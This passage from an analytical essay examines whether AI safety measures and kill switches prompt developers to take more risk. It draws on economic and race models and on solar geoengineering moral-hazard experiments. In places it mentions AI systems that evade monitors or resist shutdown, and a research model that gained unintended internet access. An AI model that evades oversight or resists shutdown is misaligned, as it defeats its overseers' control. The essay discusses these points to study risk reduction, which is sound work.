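If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer deploys nothing dangerous at all.

If *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Doubling the safety work to 4 would raise the chance of survival to 0.78 if the developer left capability at 1. But the developer now prefers *C* = 3, so the extra safety work lowers the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.47.

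This happens because doubling *S* halves the risk that comes with each extra unit of capability, so the developer keeps adding capability until *C* + *k* has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, capability triples, from 1 to 3. This choice makes sense for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but people who care more than it does about surviving and less about having powerful AI lose out.

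| *k* | Capability chosen, *S* = 2 | Survival | Capability chosen, *S* = 4 | Survival | Survival at *S* = 4 if capability had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

A developer with *k* = 0 thinks life without AI is no better than extinction. It doubles capability whenever safety work doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 0.37. A developer with a negative *k* thinks life without AI is worse than extinction. It takes enormous risks to begin with, and safety work improves the chance of survival, though by less than it would if capability stayed the same. Safety work backfires when *k* is positive, which is the more typical case according to the essay.

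The paper distinguishes risk compensation, where the developer raises *C*, from crowding out, where the developer does less safety work because somebody else has done some (a narrower meaning than the usual one in economics). The model includes only risk compensation, because its developer does no safety work to cut. After installing a shutdown system, a real company might both shorten its testing and train a bigger model, and a study that looked only at the testing budget would miss the bigger model.

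Developers may also misjudge how well a safety measure works. Suppose, with *k* = 1, that a new measure raises *S* from 2 to only 2.2, but the developer believes it has raised it to 4. The developer chooses *C* = 3, and the chance of survival drops to 0.26. If the measure really does raise *S* to 4 but the developer thinks it is useless, capability stays at 1 and the chance of survival rises by the full amount, to 0.78. The author therefore advises people who want to reduce risk to prefer measures that work better than developers think they do. A developer that always overestimates safety by the same proportion takes too much risk throughout, but extra safety work still moves the chance of survival in the same direction as it would without the error.

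### Are developers holding back?

So far the developer has always had more to gain from a more capable system. Suppose instead that, with the available technology, nothing above *C* = 3 is worth building. With *k* = 1, the developer reaches that ceiling when *S* = 4. Until then, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, which falls to 0.47. After that, the developer can't offset further safety work by building a more capable system, so the chance of survival rises to 0.69 at *S* = 8 and 0.78 at *S* = 12.

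Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so hardly anyone would die in a crash. Once planes became safe enough for passengers, flights and deaths both increased. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset them by taking more risks, because even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a little time and money.

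The main objection to applying the model to AI is that developers are already going as fast as they can. One reader of the essay argued that nobody was holding back much for safety, and that perhaps nobody ever would. Safety work makes such developers safer, because they have no caution to give up in response. The same reader added that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one developer who sees no danger will press ahead alone.

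The author mostly agreed that this was true at the time, and did not claim that risk compensation was already large in AI, but expected it to grow. If a future system offered something close to utopia but also carried a serious chance of disaster, its developer would have strong reasons both to go further and to hold back, so a new safety measure could greatly affect its decision. This may already have happened on a small scale. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes the chatbots more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

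Much of the caution that AI companies expressed in 2026 was conditional on everyone else being cautious too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In September, some of the same people called for a slowdown. A company that wishes its rivals would slow down may still be developing AI as fast as it can, and in that case it has no restraint for a fallback to weaken.

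Formal commitments didn't slow anyone either. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because the company actually stopped work. It announced a two-week pause of some training in August, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in November that it had resumed the work with new controls, which included cutting off live internet access during training and a fallback system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

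That is what risk compensation would look like, but a careful company would do the same. The risk is higher than before only if the resumed training adds more danger than the new controls remove, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether it does. We also don't know whether OpenAI would have restarted on the same date without the halt system. The pauses show that safety fears sometimes stop a developer, so the objection that nobody is holding back is no longer true everywhere. But they lasted two weeks or less, which suggests that developers were showing only limited restraint for a fallback to weaken at that point. A company that held back its best model for a year because it feared losing control of it would be much more likely to change its mind if it had a convincing off switch.

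### What rivals change

Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies compete by trading safety for performance. Each level of safety limits how well a company's system can perform. A safety breakthrough lets companies build the same system with less risk, or a better system with the same risk. Competition pushes them towards the better system, and they can end up facing the same risk of disaster as before.

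The model also includes a performance boundary, beyond which higher performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that pay little attention to safety are already at this boundary, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Somewhat careful companies are below it and may use a small improvement entirely to increase performance. They become safer only when safety gets cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. In this model, safety research therefore helps most when the companies using it are the least careful.

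Safety improvements are much less likely to increase total risk in Modeling Cooperation's model than in the single-developer model. They do so only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. The group considers these conditions so restrictive that the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. The single-developer model produces this result so readily because it starts with a developer that has unlimited room to grow and a good reason to be careful.

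Gan's model has three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to outperforming human experts in every field. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company counts only part of the danger its own speed adds, while keeping all the benefit of getting ahead. In the baseline scenario, an illustration rather than a forecast, the race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the companies respond by increasing the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

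A loss of about a third is well short of a complete reversal. Gan's companies have less room to speed up than the single developer had, since they already spend half their computing power on capability research and cannot go above 95%. The numbers also come from chosen inputs, not from observing companies, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In this model, a common limit on research would cut the risk from 75% to 6%, a far larger reduction than better safety research achieves.

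Competition can also make companies so incautious that a fallback hardly changes their behaviour. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off if one succeeds. Fear of disaster does not slow these companies, so a fallback that reduces their fear may not speed them up much. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci) finds that competing companies may also delay, so that they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves.

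### Safe enough to release, too dangerous for everyone else

Making an AI system safer can leave society worse off, even if the system becomes no more powerful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. Even a selfish developer won't release a very unsafe system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. The developer will release a very safe system, and little will go wrong. At some level of safety in between, releasing the system is worth the risk to the developer but not to everybody else.

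Suppose releasing a system brings 10 units of benefit to its developer and 10 to other people, while a disaster would do 100 units of harm to the developer and 900 to everyone else. The developer will release the system if the risk of disaster is below 10%, but release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the risk is below 2%. If safety research cuts the risk from 15% to 5%, the developer will release the system, and society will face an expected loss of 50 in exchange for benefits of 20.

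A shutdown system that halves the damage from any disaster raises the risk the developer will accept to 20% and the risk society should accept to 4%, which widens the gap between them. The developer now releases an AI system with a 15% risk, which it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and that system does 75 units of expected damage. But the developer would have released a system with a 3% risk anyway, and the shutdown system cuts its expected damage from 30 units to 15, less than its benefit of 20. Whether the fallback helps therefore depends on which systems developers have ready.

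Guest and colleagues suggest licences as one way out of the valley, because a regulator could block a release that suits only the developer. As a fallback, they also recommend that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, in case they have overestimated its safety. The two measures work well together because withdrawing a system limits the damage from an honest mistake, while the licence stops a developer from treating that option as permission to release something riskier.

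### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested behaviour directly, though with members of the public playing AI companies. They recruited people online and paired them up, and each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. Unsafe development paid more immediately and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. Whoever got furthest won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose it.

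At the 90% level, two people who chose Safe throughout could each expect about 59 units, compared with about 7 each if both chose Unsafe throughout. Yet from the second round onwards, people in that group chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same rate as in the 60% group. The rate in the 10% group was 64%.

If a lower maximum risk counts as better protection, the rise from 56% to 64% is in the direction that risk compensation predicts. But the rise is small for such a large difference in danger, and the evidence for it is not strong. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90% risk, found no effect. They added the 10% group later, and about two thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk. When they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences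 between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and there were signs that falling behind also made them less careful. These patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect, but they fit the idea that a developer watches its rivals more closely than its own safety margin. If so, a fallback would have little influence either way. We can't infer from the experiment how a company would treat a fallback that protects the public, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had been careless, and no player had an off switch.

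### Does safety work only postpone the failure?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the argument further. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse. AI safety work, they argue, may be like the chalk. Their argument needs three claims about AI:

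- a serious failure will happen sooner or later;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go;
- safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.

If all three claims are true, and we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, then we should stop making AI safer. The paper presents this as a puzzle and invites readers to find the faulty step.

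One way to reject the argument is to deny that failure is certain. Safety might improve faster than danger grows, in which case extra time would do more than make an eventual failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people, rules and power switches, while causing damage takes no precision. That is a good reason to expect some failures, but a weaker reason to be certain of a catastrophic one. If there is a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, safety work that improves this chance could be worthwhile even if it leads to a worse outcome in the remaining cases.

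An off switch is closest to the response they call mitigation, which accepts that a failure will happen and tries to limit the damage. They list research on making AI systems safe to interrupt as an example. They don't object to ordinary efforts to limit damage unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI, but they doubt that such efforts could keep pace with a system of growing power. They also think that mitigation can make failure worse by delaying it. If damage grows in proportion to power, a switch that halves the damage leaves us better off unless AI is more than twice as powerful when it fails as it would have been without the switch. Their argument therefore holds only if the switch causes a large increase in power, and they don't estimate how large the increase would be.

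Whether an off switch delays failure depends on what counts as a failure. Better containment can delay or prevent an AI agent's escape, whereas an off switch can stop an agent that has already escaped. Cappelen and colleagues define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. By that definition, a shutdown that ends an incident after 50 deaths has prevented a failure, and the first failure will come later, from a stronger system. But the 50 deaths would give everyone a strong warning before then, which a climber doesn't get from chalk that delays her fall.

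Readers on the online forum LessWrong raised two further objections to *AI Safety*. One said the argument overlooks a pause, the main safety measure many campaigners want, which would keep the climber where she is. Another, who otherwise found the argument worrying, said people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising way to control advanced AI. If so, safety measures have little effect on how powerful AI is when it fails, and the third claim is wrong. This is the earlier dispute about whether developers are holding back.

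### When the protection is an off switch

An off switch differs from most safety work because it may work well on weak systems and badly on strong ones. This difference matters in the single-developer model. With *k* = 1, *S* = 2 and a ceiling of 3, a developer without a switch chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. A switch that halved the chance of catastrophe for a system of any strength would lead the developer to raise *C* to 3. The chance of survival would still be 0.61, because the developer would have used the whole benefit to increase capability.

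But suppose the switch halves the danger for systems up to *C* = 1 and does nothing for stronger ones. The developer then has a good reason to stay at 1, and the chance of survival rises to 0.80. The essay's author recommends this kind of safety work in general, meaning work that makes moderately capable systems much safer without doing the same for the ones developers are afraid to deploy.

Real kill switches are probably more like the limited one, since a more capable system should be better at evading its monitors and resisting shutdown. That is encouraging only if developers know where the limit is. A developer that wrongly expects the limited switch to work at every level will choose *C* = 3, where it has no protection, and the chance of survival will fall to 0.22. Engineers know more about their switch than voters do, but their company has a commercial interest in believing that it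 works. Testing shutdown against the strongest systems and publishing the failures would therefore reduce risk compensation as well as improve the switch.

An off switch can encourage a developer to go faster, but unlike some other safety work, it doesn't make models more capable. Guest and colleagues note that getting a model to do what its developer intends makes it more useful as well as safer, and more useful models can help researchers build the next generation.

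Finally, a fallback can make it easier for developers to be cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies may each want to stop if the other does, but stopping is permanent and neither wants to go first. An emergency shutdown is temporary, and a safe fallback further reduces what a company loses by shutting down, so a company may be more willing to go first. The models of safety work omit this effect because their protection works automatically once it is in place, whereas an off switch does nothing until a person decides to use it.

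## Did learning about solar geoengineering weaken support for cutting emissions?

Researchers have tested the moral hazard hypothesis on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The best-known proposal is to spray sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere, where they would scatter some sunlight, much as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Nobody has done this at scale, and climate scientists are unsure how it would affect the ozone layer and local weather. It would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. It resembles an AI kill switch fairly closely, because both are drastic measures that limit the damage without dealing with the cause. Critics fear that people who hear about solar geoengineering will push less hard for prevention, which here means cutting emissions.

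The fear that solar geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions fuelled political resistance that delayed a very basic field experiment by Cambridge University scientists, involving a water hose attached to a helium balloon, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people's values shape their views on science. In a New Scientist survey of 120 climate researchers, 68% put this effect among the most serious risks of solar geoengineering, as SRM360, a website about the technology, reported. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed a representative UK sample an argument either for or against the existence of the effect, known as moral hazard, and people found the argument for it more convincing. But someone can believe that geoengineering weakens other people's support for emission cuts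 and still support the cuts as much as before.

To test whether learning about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions, researchers choose at random who reads about it, then compare readers' support with non-readers'. Few people know about the technology beforehand, which helps the comparison. Kaitlin Raimi, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, said in Resources for the Future's *Nature vs Unnature* that only 15 to 25% of people say they have heard of it, and that people tend to exaggerate what they know. These experiments measure public support, not what energy companies or governments would do.

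### Offsets, donations and newsletters

In spring 2015, Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German internet users €10 each and let them spend as much of it as they liked on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and paid for a 50 kg cut in carbon dioxide emissions elsewhere. Everyone first read about climate change. One group then read about the risks and benefits of spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. Another read more about future climate change, to check that any difference came from the information about geoengineering and not from the longer text.

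People who had read about geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 among those who read a basic text and 4.22 among those who read a longer climate text. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. But when Merk et al. adjusted for education, age and several attitudes, the gap between the geoengineering group and the basic group grew to 0.77 offsets and became statistically significant (*p* = 0.011). If the geoengineering text had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 90 experiments.

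The adjustment is a weakness because several of those attitudes, such as how morally obliged people felt to help, came from questions they answered after reading the text. If the text made some people feel obliged, comparing readers and non-readers with the same sense of obligation means comparing a group that includes people the text changed with a group that felt that way anyway. Random assignment then no longer ensures that the two groups are alike. Merk et al. also left out 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, 375 of them for taking less than 12 minutes. Setting a minimum time was a sensible way to remove careless readers, but the same minimum can select different people in each group when some groups have more to read.

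The reason people bought more offsets is also unclear. Alarm may not explain it. Of those who read about geoengineering, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and only 3% said less, but people whose alarm hadn't changed bought about as many extra offsets as those who had become more alarmed. Merk et al. suggested that participants saw the technology itself as a threat and paid for offsets to make its use less likely. That doesn't easily explain why people who had no objection to laboratory research on it also bought more. There was no sign of moral hazard, even among those who thought geoengineering would work.

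In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a larger test on 2,284 Americans and hid its purpose from them. Everyone read a short text on abortion, another on gene editing, and a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence for answering questions about the texts, and could keep it or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They could also click on links to real petitions, one of them about the climate.

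Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found no statistically significant difference between people who read about geoengineering and people who read about racism on any of the five outcomes they compared. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8% of the racism group and 14.3% of those who read about cutting emissions. In the same order, 15.3%, 15.8% and 16.2% clicked on the climate petition. Average support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71 in the geoengineering group and about 3.8 in the other two.

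People who read about geoengineering rated themselves less likely to reduce their own emissions over the next year than people who read about cutting emissions. The average rating was 3.25 after the geoengineering text, 3.45 after the one on cutting emissions and 3.29 after one on racism. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a gap as large as the one between the geoengineering and emission-cuts groups would arise by chance in only about one in 200 experiments. It was the largest gap among several outcomes, though, so it may still be a fluke. The result suggests that reading about geoengineering could do no harm compared with reading nothing about the climate, but still do less good than reading about emission cuts. This matters if an article about the fallback replaces one about prevention.

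In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed Facebook advertisements for a large US environmental group to about 340,000 users over three experiments. They counted how many "liked" the group's page or signed up to its newsletter. The newsletter experiment reached about 91,000 people who had shown an interest in the environment. Some saw an advertisement that talked only about cutting emissions. Others saw one that offered solar geoengineering as a substitute for emission cuts, or one that dismissed it with the words "Don't be distracted by solar geoengineering."

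Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after the plain advertisement, 1.25% after the substitute version and 0.89% after the dismissive version, which told people not to be distracted. The dismissive version therefore reduced the liberal sign-up rate by more than half. The rates for moderates, in the same order, were 1.34%, 0.90% and 0.86%. Conservatives also signed up slightly less after the substitute and dismissive versions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

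The fall in sign-ups doesn't necessarily show weaker support for cutting emissions, though Merk and Wagner call it crowding out. The geoengineering advertisements were longer and dealt with an unfamiliar subject, so people may have lost interest. The substitute version also asked them to support a different cause, the group's work on geoengineering. When Merk and Wagner used the dismissive wording to ask for a public "like" instead, the response among moderates rose from 2.55% to 3.56%. In another experiment that reached about 172,000 users, describing geoengineering as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy made no significant difference. The fall in sign-ups is better evidence that a fallback competes for attention than that it changes people's views on cutting emissions.

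### Support for a carbon tax

Surveys about taxes have also found little sign of moral hazard. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a nationally representative survey experiment in Britain in which a brief introduction to solar geoengineering did not change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote in a referendum on a carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Of the people who first read about solar geoengineering, 68.7% said they would vote for the tax, compared with 65.5% of those who didn't. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.172), but after adjustment it was 3.5 points and significant (*p* = 0.040).

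As in the German experiment, some of the adjustments used answers people gave after the text. Cherry and colleagues asked people how they would vote before asking how effective the tax would be and how much it would hurt the local economy. The control group read nothing in place of the geoengineering text, so the rise could have come from the few extra minutes the other group spent thinking about the climate.

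Most of the rise came from people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to accept that markets need regulating. Support among egalitarians was 86.1% with the text and 79.8% without it. Among people with hierarchical values it was about 46% either way. But the questions that sorted people into these groups also came after the text, and later research did not find the same pattern.

### How the description changes the effect

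The clearest evidence for moral hazard comes from experiments that presented geoengineering as a solution. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. One very optimistic description called it a major solution and suggested that little more would need doing. People who read this description worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. People who read that geoengineering would deal with only part of the problem showed no significant drop.

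A third description presented geoengineering as disastrous, and support for emission cuts fell again. This doesn't fit the alarm effect, in which a frightening fallback should make prevention more attractive. Some readers may have decided that the situation was hopeless, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The result also gives reason to doubt that campaigners can raise support for prevention just by making a fallback sound dreadful. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a message that a shutdown would cause chaos.

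Research on carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, began with a more worrying result. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 US adults and found that reading about some kinds of removal indirectly reduced support for climate policies by making climate change seem less threatening. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reported that the effect appeared across the political spectrum but was especially strong among conservatives. It occurred when people read about technologies such as machines that capture carbon from the air, but not when they read about planting forests. Reading about forests raised support among conservatives, possibly because people saw planting them as more natural or as too small a measure to make much difference.

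An indirect effect is limited evidence that the text weakened support. It combines two links, from the text to a lower sense of threat and from a lower sense of threat to weaker support. The researchers assigned the text at random, so they could test the first link properly, but the second is only a correlation because they didn't randomise people's sense of threat. The text could also have raised support in some other way, so total support might not have fallen.

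CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* reported that the same team, Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, found no loss of policy support in two later experiments. They examined whether earlier results disagreed because researchers had described the technologies differently. They also controlled for the effect of simply thinking about the climate, a control that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo consider essential. People who have time to think about carbon removal don't seem to treat it as a replacement for emission cuts either. CSPO's *Climate Conundrum Report Interim* (2026) describes two day-long forums, in Boston and Vancouver, where 113 people mostly saw it as a supplement. The forums had no control group, so we don't know whether the discussion changed their views.

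### Four groups and two messages

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, tested the hypothesis in a way that deals with several of these problems. They registered their analysis plan, then surveyed 2,509 US residents on 30 April 2024. They asked about political views and concern about global warming before showing any messages, so they could safely adjust for the answers.

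Everyone read a short explanation of global warming, including the fact that past emissions will keep heating the planet for hundreds or even thousands of years. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of four groups:

- a control group that read nothing more;
- a group that read that cutting emissions is essential, with the main steps to take;
- a group that read about spraying aerosols into the stratosphere;
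- a group that read both messages, starting with the one about cutting emissions.

In this factorial design, people received one message, the other, both or neither. The design can show whether news of a fallback affects people differently when they have also just heard the case for prevention. The geoengineering message said that emission cuts would not repair the atmosphere immediately, so scientists were looking for other ways to cool the planet. It described benefits and risks, and left readers to decide whether the technology would replace emission cuts or add to them.

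About 70% of those who read the message later recognised that some experts consider releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere promising, compared with about 20% of the other participants. At the end of the survey, everyone rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards, subsidies for renewable energy and an international treaty. Antoan and colleagues averaged the ratings and measured changes in the average in units of standard deviation, which reflects how widely people's answers vary.

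Average support was slightly higher with either message than without it, but no difference was statistically significant. Among people who read both messages, support was 0.053 standard deviations higher than in the control group (*p* = 0.099).

The geoengineering message had a much clearer effect on people's beliefs. It raised agreement, by 0.195 standard deviations, that without emission cuts now the world would probably have to deploy unproven technologies with harmful consequences. It also lowered belief, by 0.144 standard deviations, that technology could solve global warming within 50 years without significant emission cuts. Both changes were far too large to be due to chance. The message about cutting emissions also weakened belief in a technical fix, but by less. Reading about one technical fix and its risks therefore made people more doubtful that a technical fix would be enough,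 the opposite of what the moral hazard hypothesis predicts.

Worry about global warming itself rose by only 0.036 standard deviations across everyone who read about geoengineering, and that rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.066). The rise over the control group was statistically significant only for people who read about geoengineering alone. These people also became slightly less confident that emission cuts would limit warming, whereas people who read both messages became more confident.

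People became much more doubtful about technical fixes but didn't want stronger policies. Many may already have supported the policies about as strongly as the scale allowed. The order of the questions could be another reason. Everyone, including the control group, answered the question about unproven and harmful technologies before rating the policies. That question may have given the same worry to people who had not seen the geoengineering message, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

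### Which people changed their minds?

Antoan and colleagues found hints that the geoengineering message raised policy support most among people who cared least about global warming. Support rose by about 0.12 standard deviations among those who were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Liberals, if anything, became slightly less supportive. Neither group differed significantly from everyone else, but the direction is the reverse of what Cherry and colleagues found for egalitarians and communitarians, who are often liberals. Neither pattern is reliable enough for campaigners to use in choosing whom to target.

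Researchers also disagree about whether learning about geoengineering makes conservatives more willing to accept climate science. The Cultural Cognition Project ran an experiment in the US and Britain, found no moral hazard, and reported that information about geoengineering might reduce polarisation. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment's text oversold the technology. Raimi and colleagues later found that reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical of human-caused climate change.

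Who delivers a message about geoengineering may matter more than how it is worded. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, showed 2,000 American voters messages from different partisan sources. Some presented geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, some as a substitute and some as a moral hazard. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party strongly affected trust in the messenger and support for geoengineering, and outweighed any effect of the wording. Support for geoengineering isn't the same as support for emission cuts, so this study doesn't measure moral hazard. It is still relevant because most of the other experiments used a neutral text with no politician attached, which people seldom get outside a survey.

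The effect of reading about geoengineering once may also be a poor guide to the effect of years of news coverage. *Public response to solar geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) found that media coverage could have a strong and lasting effect on people's opinions of geoengineering, depending on how it presented the subject. Public opinion is also changing. Raimi said in late 2025 that there had recently been a big increase in proposed bans in American states, mostly from Republicans and often linked to conspiracy theories about the government controlling the weather. She expected this to make public opinion more partisan. Most of the experiments took place before this increase, when the subject was new to nearly everyone.

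### Could a small harmful effect have gone unnoticed?

Nobody seems to have pooled the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis. Raimi, who peer-reviews many of the papers, said that they mostly find no effect, or very small effects in either direction. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran a group game in which the option of geoengineering generally made players cooperate more on cutting emissions.

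An experiment that finds no significant effect may not rule out a harmful one. The last column of this table therefore gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each result, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The figures for Merk et al. and Cherry et al. are unadjusted because the adjustments use answers to questions asked after participants read the text, which may have influenced those answers.

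| Experiment | What it measured | Change with geoengineering text | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk et al. | Offsets bought, out of 10 | +0.59 | −0.1 to +1.3 |
| Cherry and colleagues | Would vote for a carbon tax | +3.2 points | −1.4 to +7.8 points |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Gave to the climate charity | +0.6 points | −2.7 to +3.9 points |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Clicked on the climate petition | −0.4 points | −3.9 to +3.1 points |
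| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Carbon tax support, from 1 to 5 | −0.08 | −0.18 to +0.01 |
| Antoan and colleagues | Support for eight policies, both messages | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.01 to +0.12 |

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. They ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15% gave to begin with, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. The narrower range in the table still allows for a loss of nearly a fifth.

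Antoan and colleagues put the tightest limit on how far support could have fallen. Their data nearly rule out any fall among people who read both messages. The estimated effect of the geoengineering message alone was also positive. If its margin of error was similar, a fall of more than about 0.06 standard deviations is unlikely. A fall of that size would take support for a policy from 50% to roughly 48%, if answers follow a bell curve. It would be hard to detect in most surveys, but could decide a close referendum.

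These limits apply to opinions stated in an online survey, where no money was at stake. The experiments with real money are better in this respect, but the amounts were small, and buying an offset with €10 from a researcher is not much like paying higher fuel prices for years.

Olaf Corry raised a more basic objection in a reply to Antoan and colleagues on an online geoengineering forum. They had concluded that worries about moral hazard shouldn't discourage research, provided that the public hears realistic messages. Corry called this "a huge leap", because elites would probably decide the future of geoengineering, and research on it could be used to justify weaker emission cuts whatever the public thought. A clear majority of Americans already wanted faster action on climate change and hadn't got it. Douglas MacMartin, also on the forum, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to government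 policy, but doubted that people would see geoengineering as a reason to stop cutting emissions "any more than people run red lights because they have airbags". A survey could test MacMartin's view of how people would react, but not Corry's concern about how research would affect policy.

### How an AI off switch differs

People are wary of solar geoengineering even when a researcher describes it neutrally. Raimi said that the more they see a technology as tampering with nature, the less they like it. That distaste may account for much of the encouraging results in these experiments. Merk et al. thought that people bought offsets partly to keep anyone from using the technology, and the largest change Antoan and colleagues found was in fear of harmful, unproven technologies. Switching off a computer doesn't sound harmful or unnatural. Most voters in the poll that Ted Lieu's office cited wanted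 a guaranteed shutdown capability for AI, so few of them can have wanted to avoid one. If people find the fallback comforting, there may be nothing to counteract the reassurance, although more drastic kinds of shutdown could still alarm them.

An off switch is also far more familiar than stratospheric aerosols. Someone who has never heard of the aerosols has to rely on the researcher's description, including its warnings. Everyone has used off switches, and they have nearly always worked. A reader may therefore assume that an AI kill switch would solve the whole problem, even if the article doesn't say so. That reader might then support prevention less, just as people supported emission cuts less after reading that geoengineering was a major solution. Saying plainly that the switch is only a partial fix might prevent this, as it seemed to for geoengineering.

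Another difference makes moral hazard less likely for AI. Cutting emissions requires ordinary people to pay more for fuel and change how they live, so they have a motive to welcome an excuse not to do it. Testing an AI model before release mostly costs its developer money, so a voter gains much less by deciding that the test is unnecessary, unless slower AI development would delay something the voter wants.

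Climate change is also an old political argument. Many people settled their views on it years ago, so a short text about aerosols is unlikely to change them much. Views about AI are newer and probably easier to change, in either direction.

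## Have people and governments with a fallback done less prevention?

In the survey experiments on geoengineering, each person read a text and decided alone. Governments and companies also have to guess what others will do, and some already have a fallback or have built their plans around one. Researchers can recreate the guessing in laboratory games played for real money. Evidence on the effects of having a fallback comes from climate policy, roads, medicine, flood defence and banking.

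### A game about a shared disaster

In a collective-risk dilemma, group members can each pay towards averting a disaster that would hit them all. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original game. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, players keep the money they have left. If it doesn't, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

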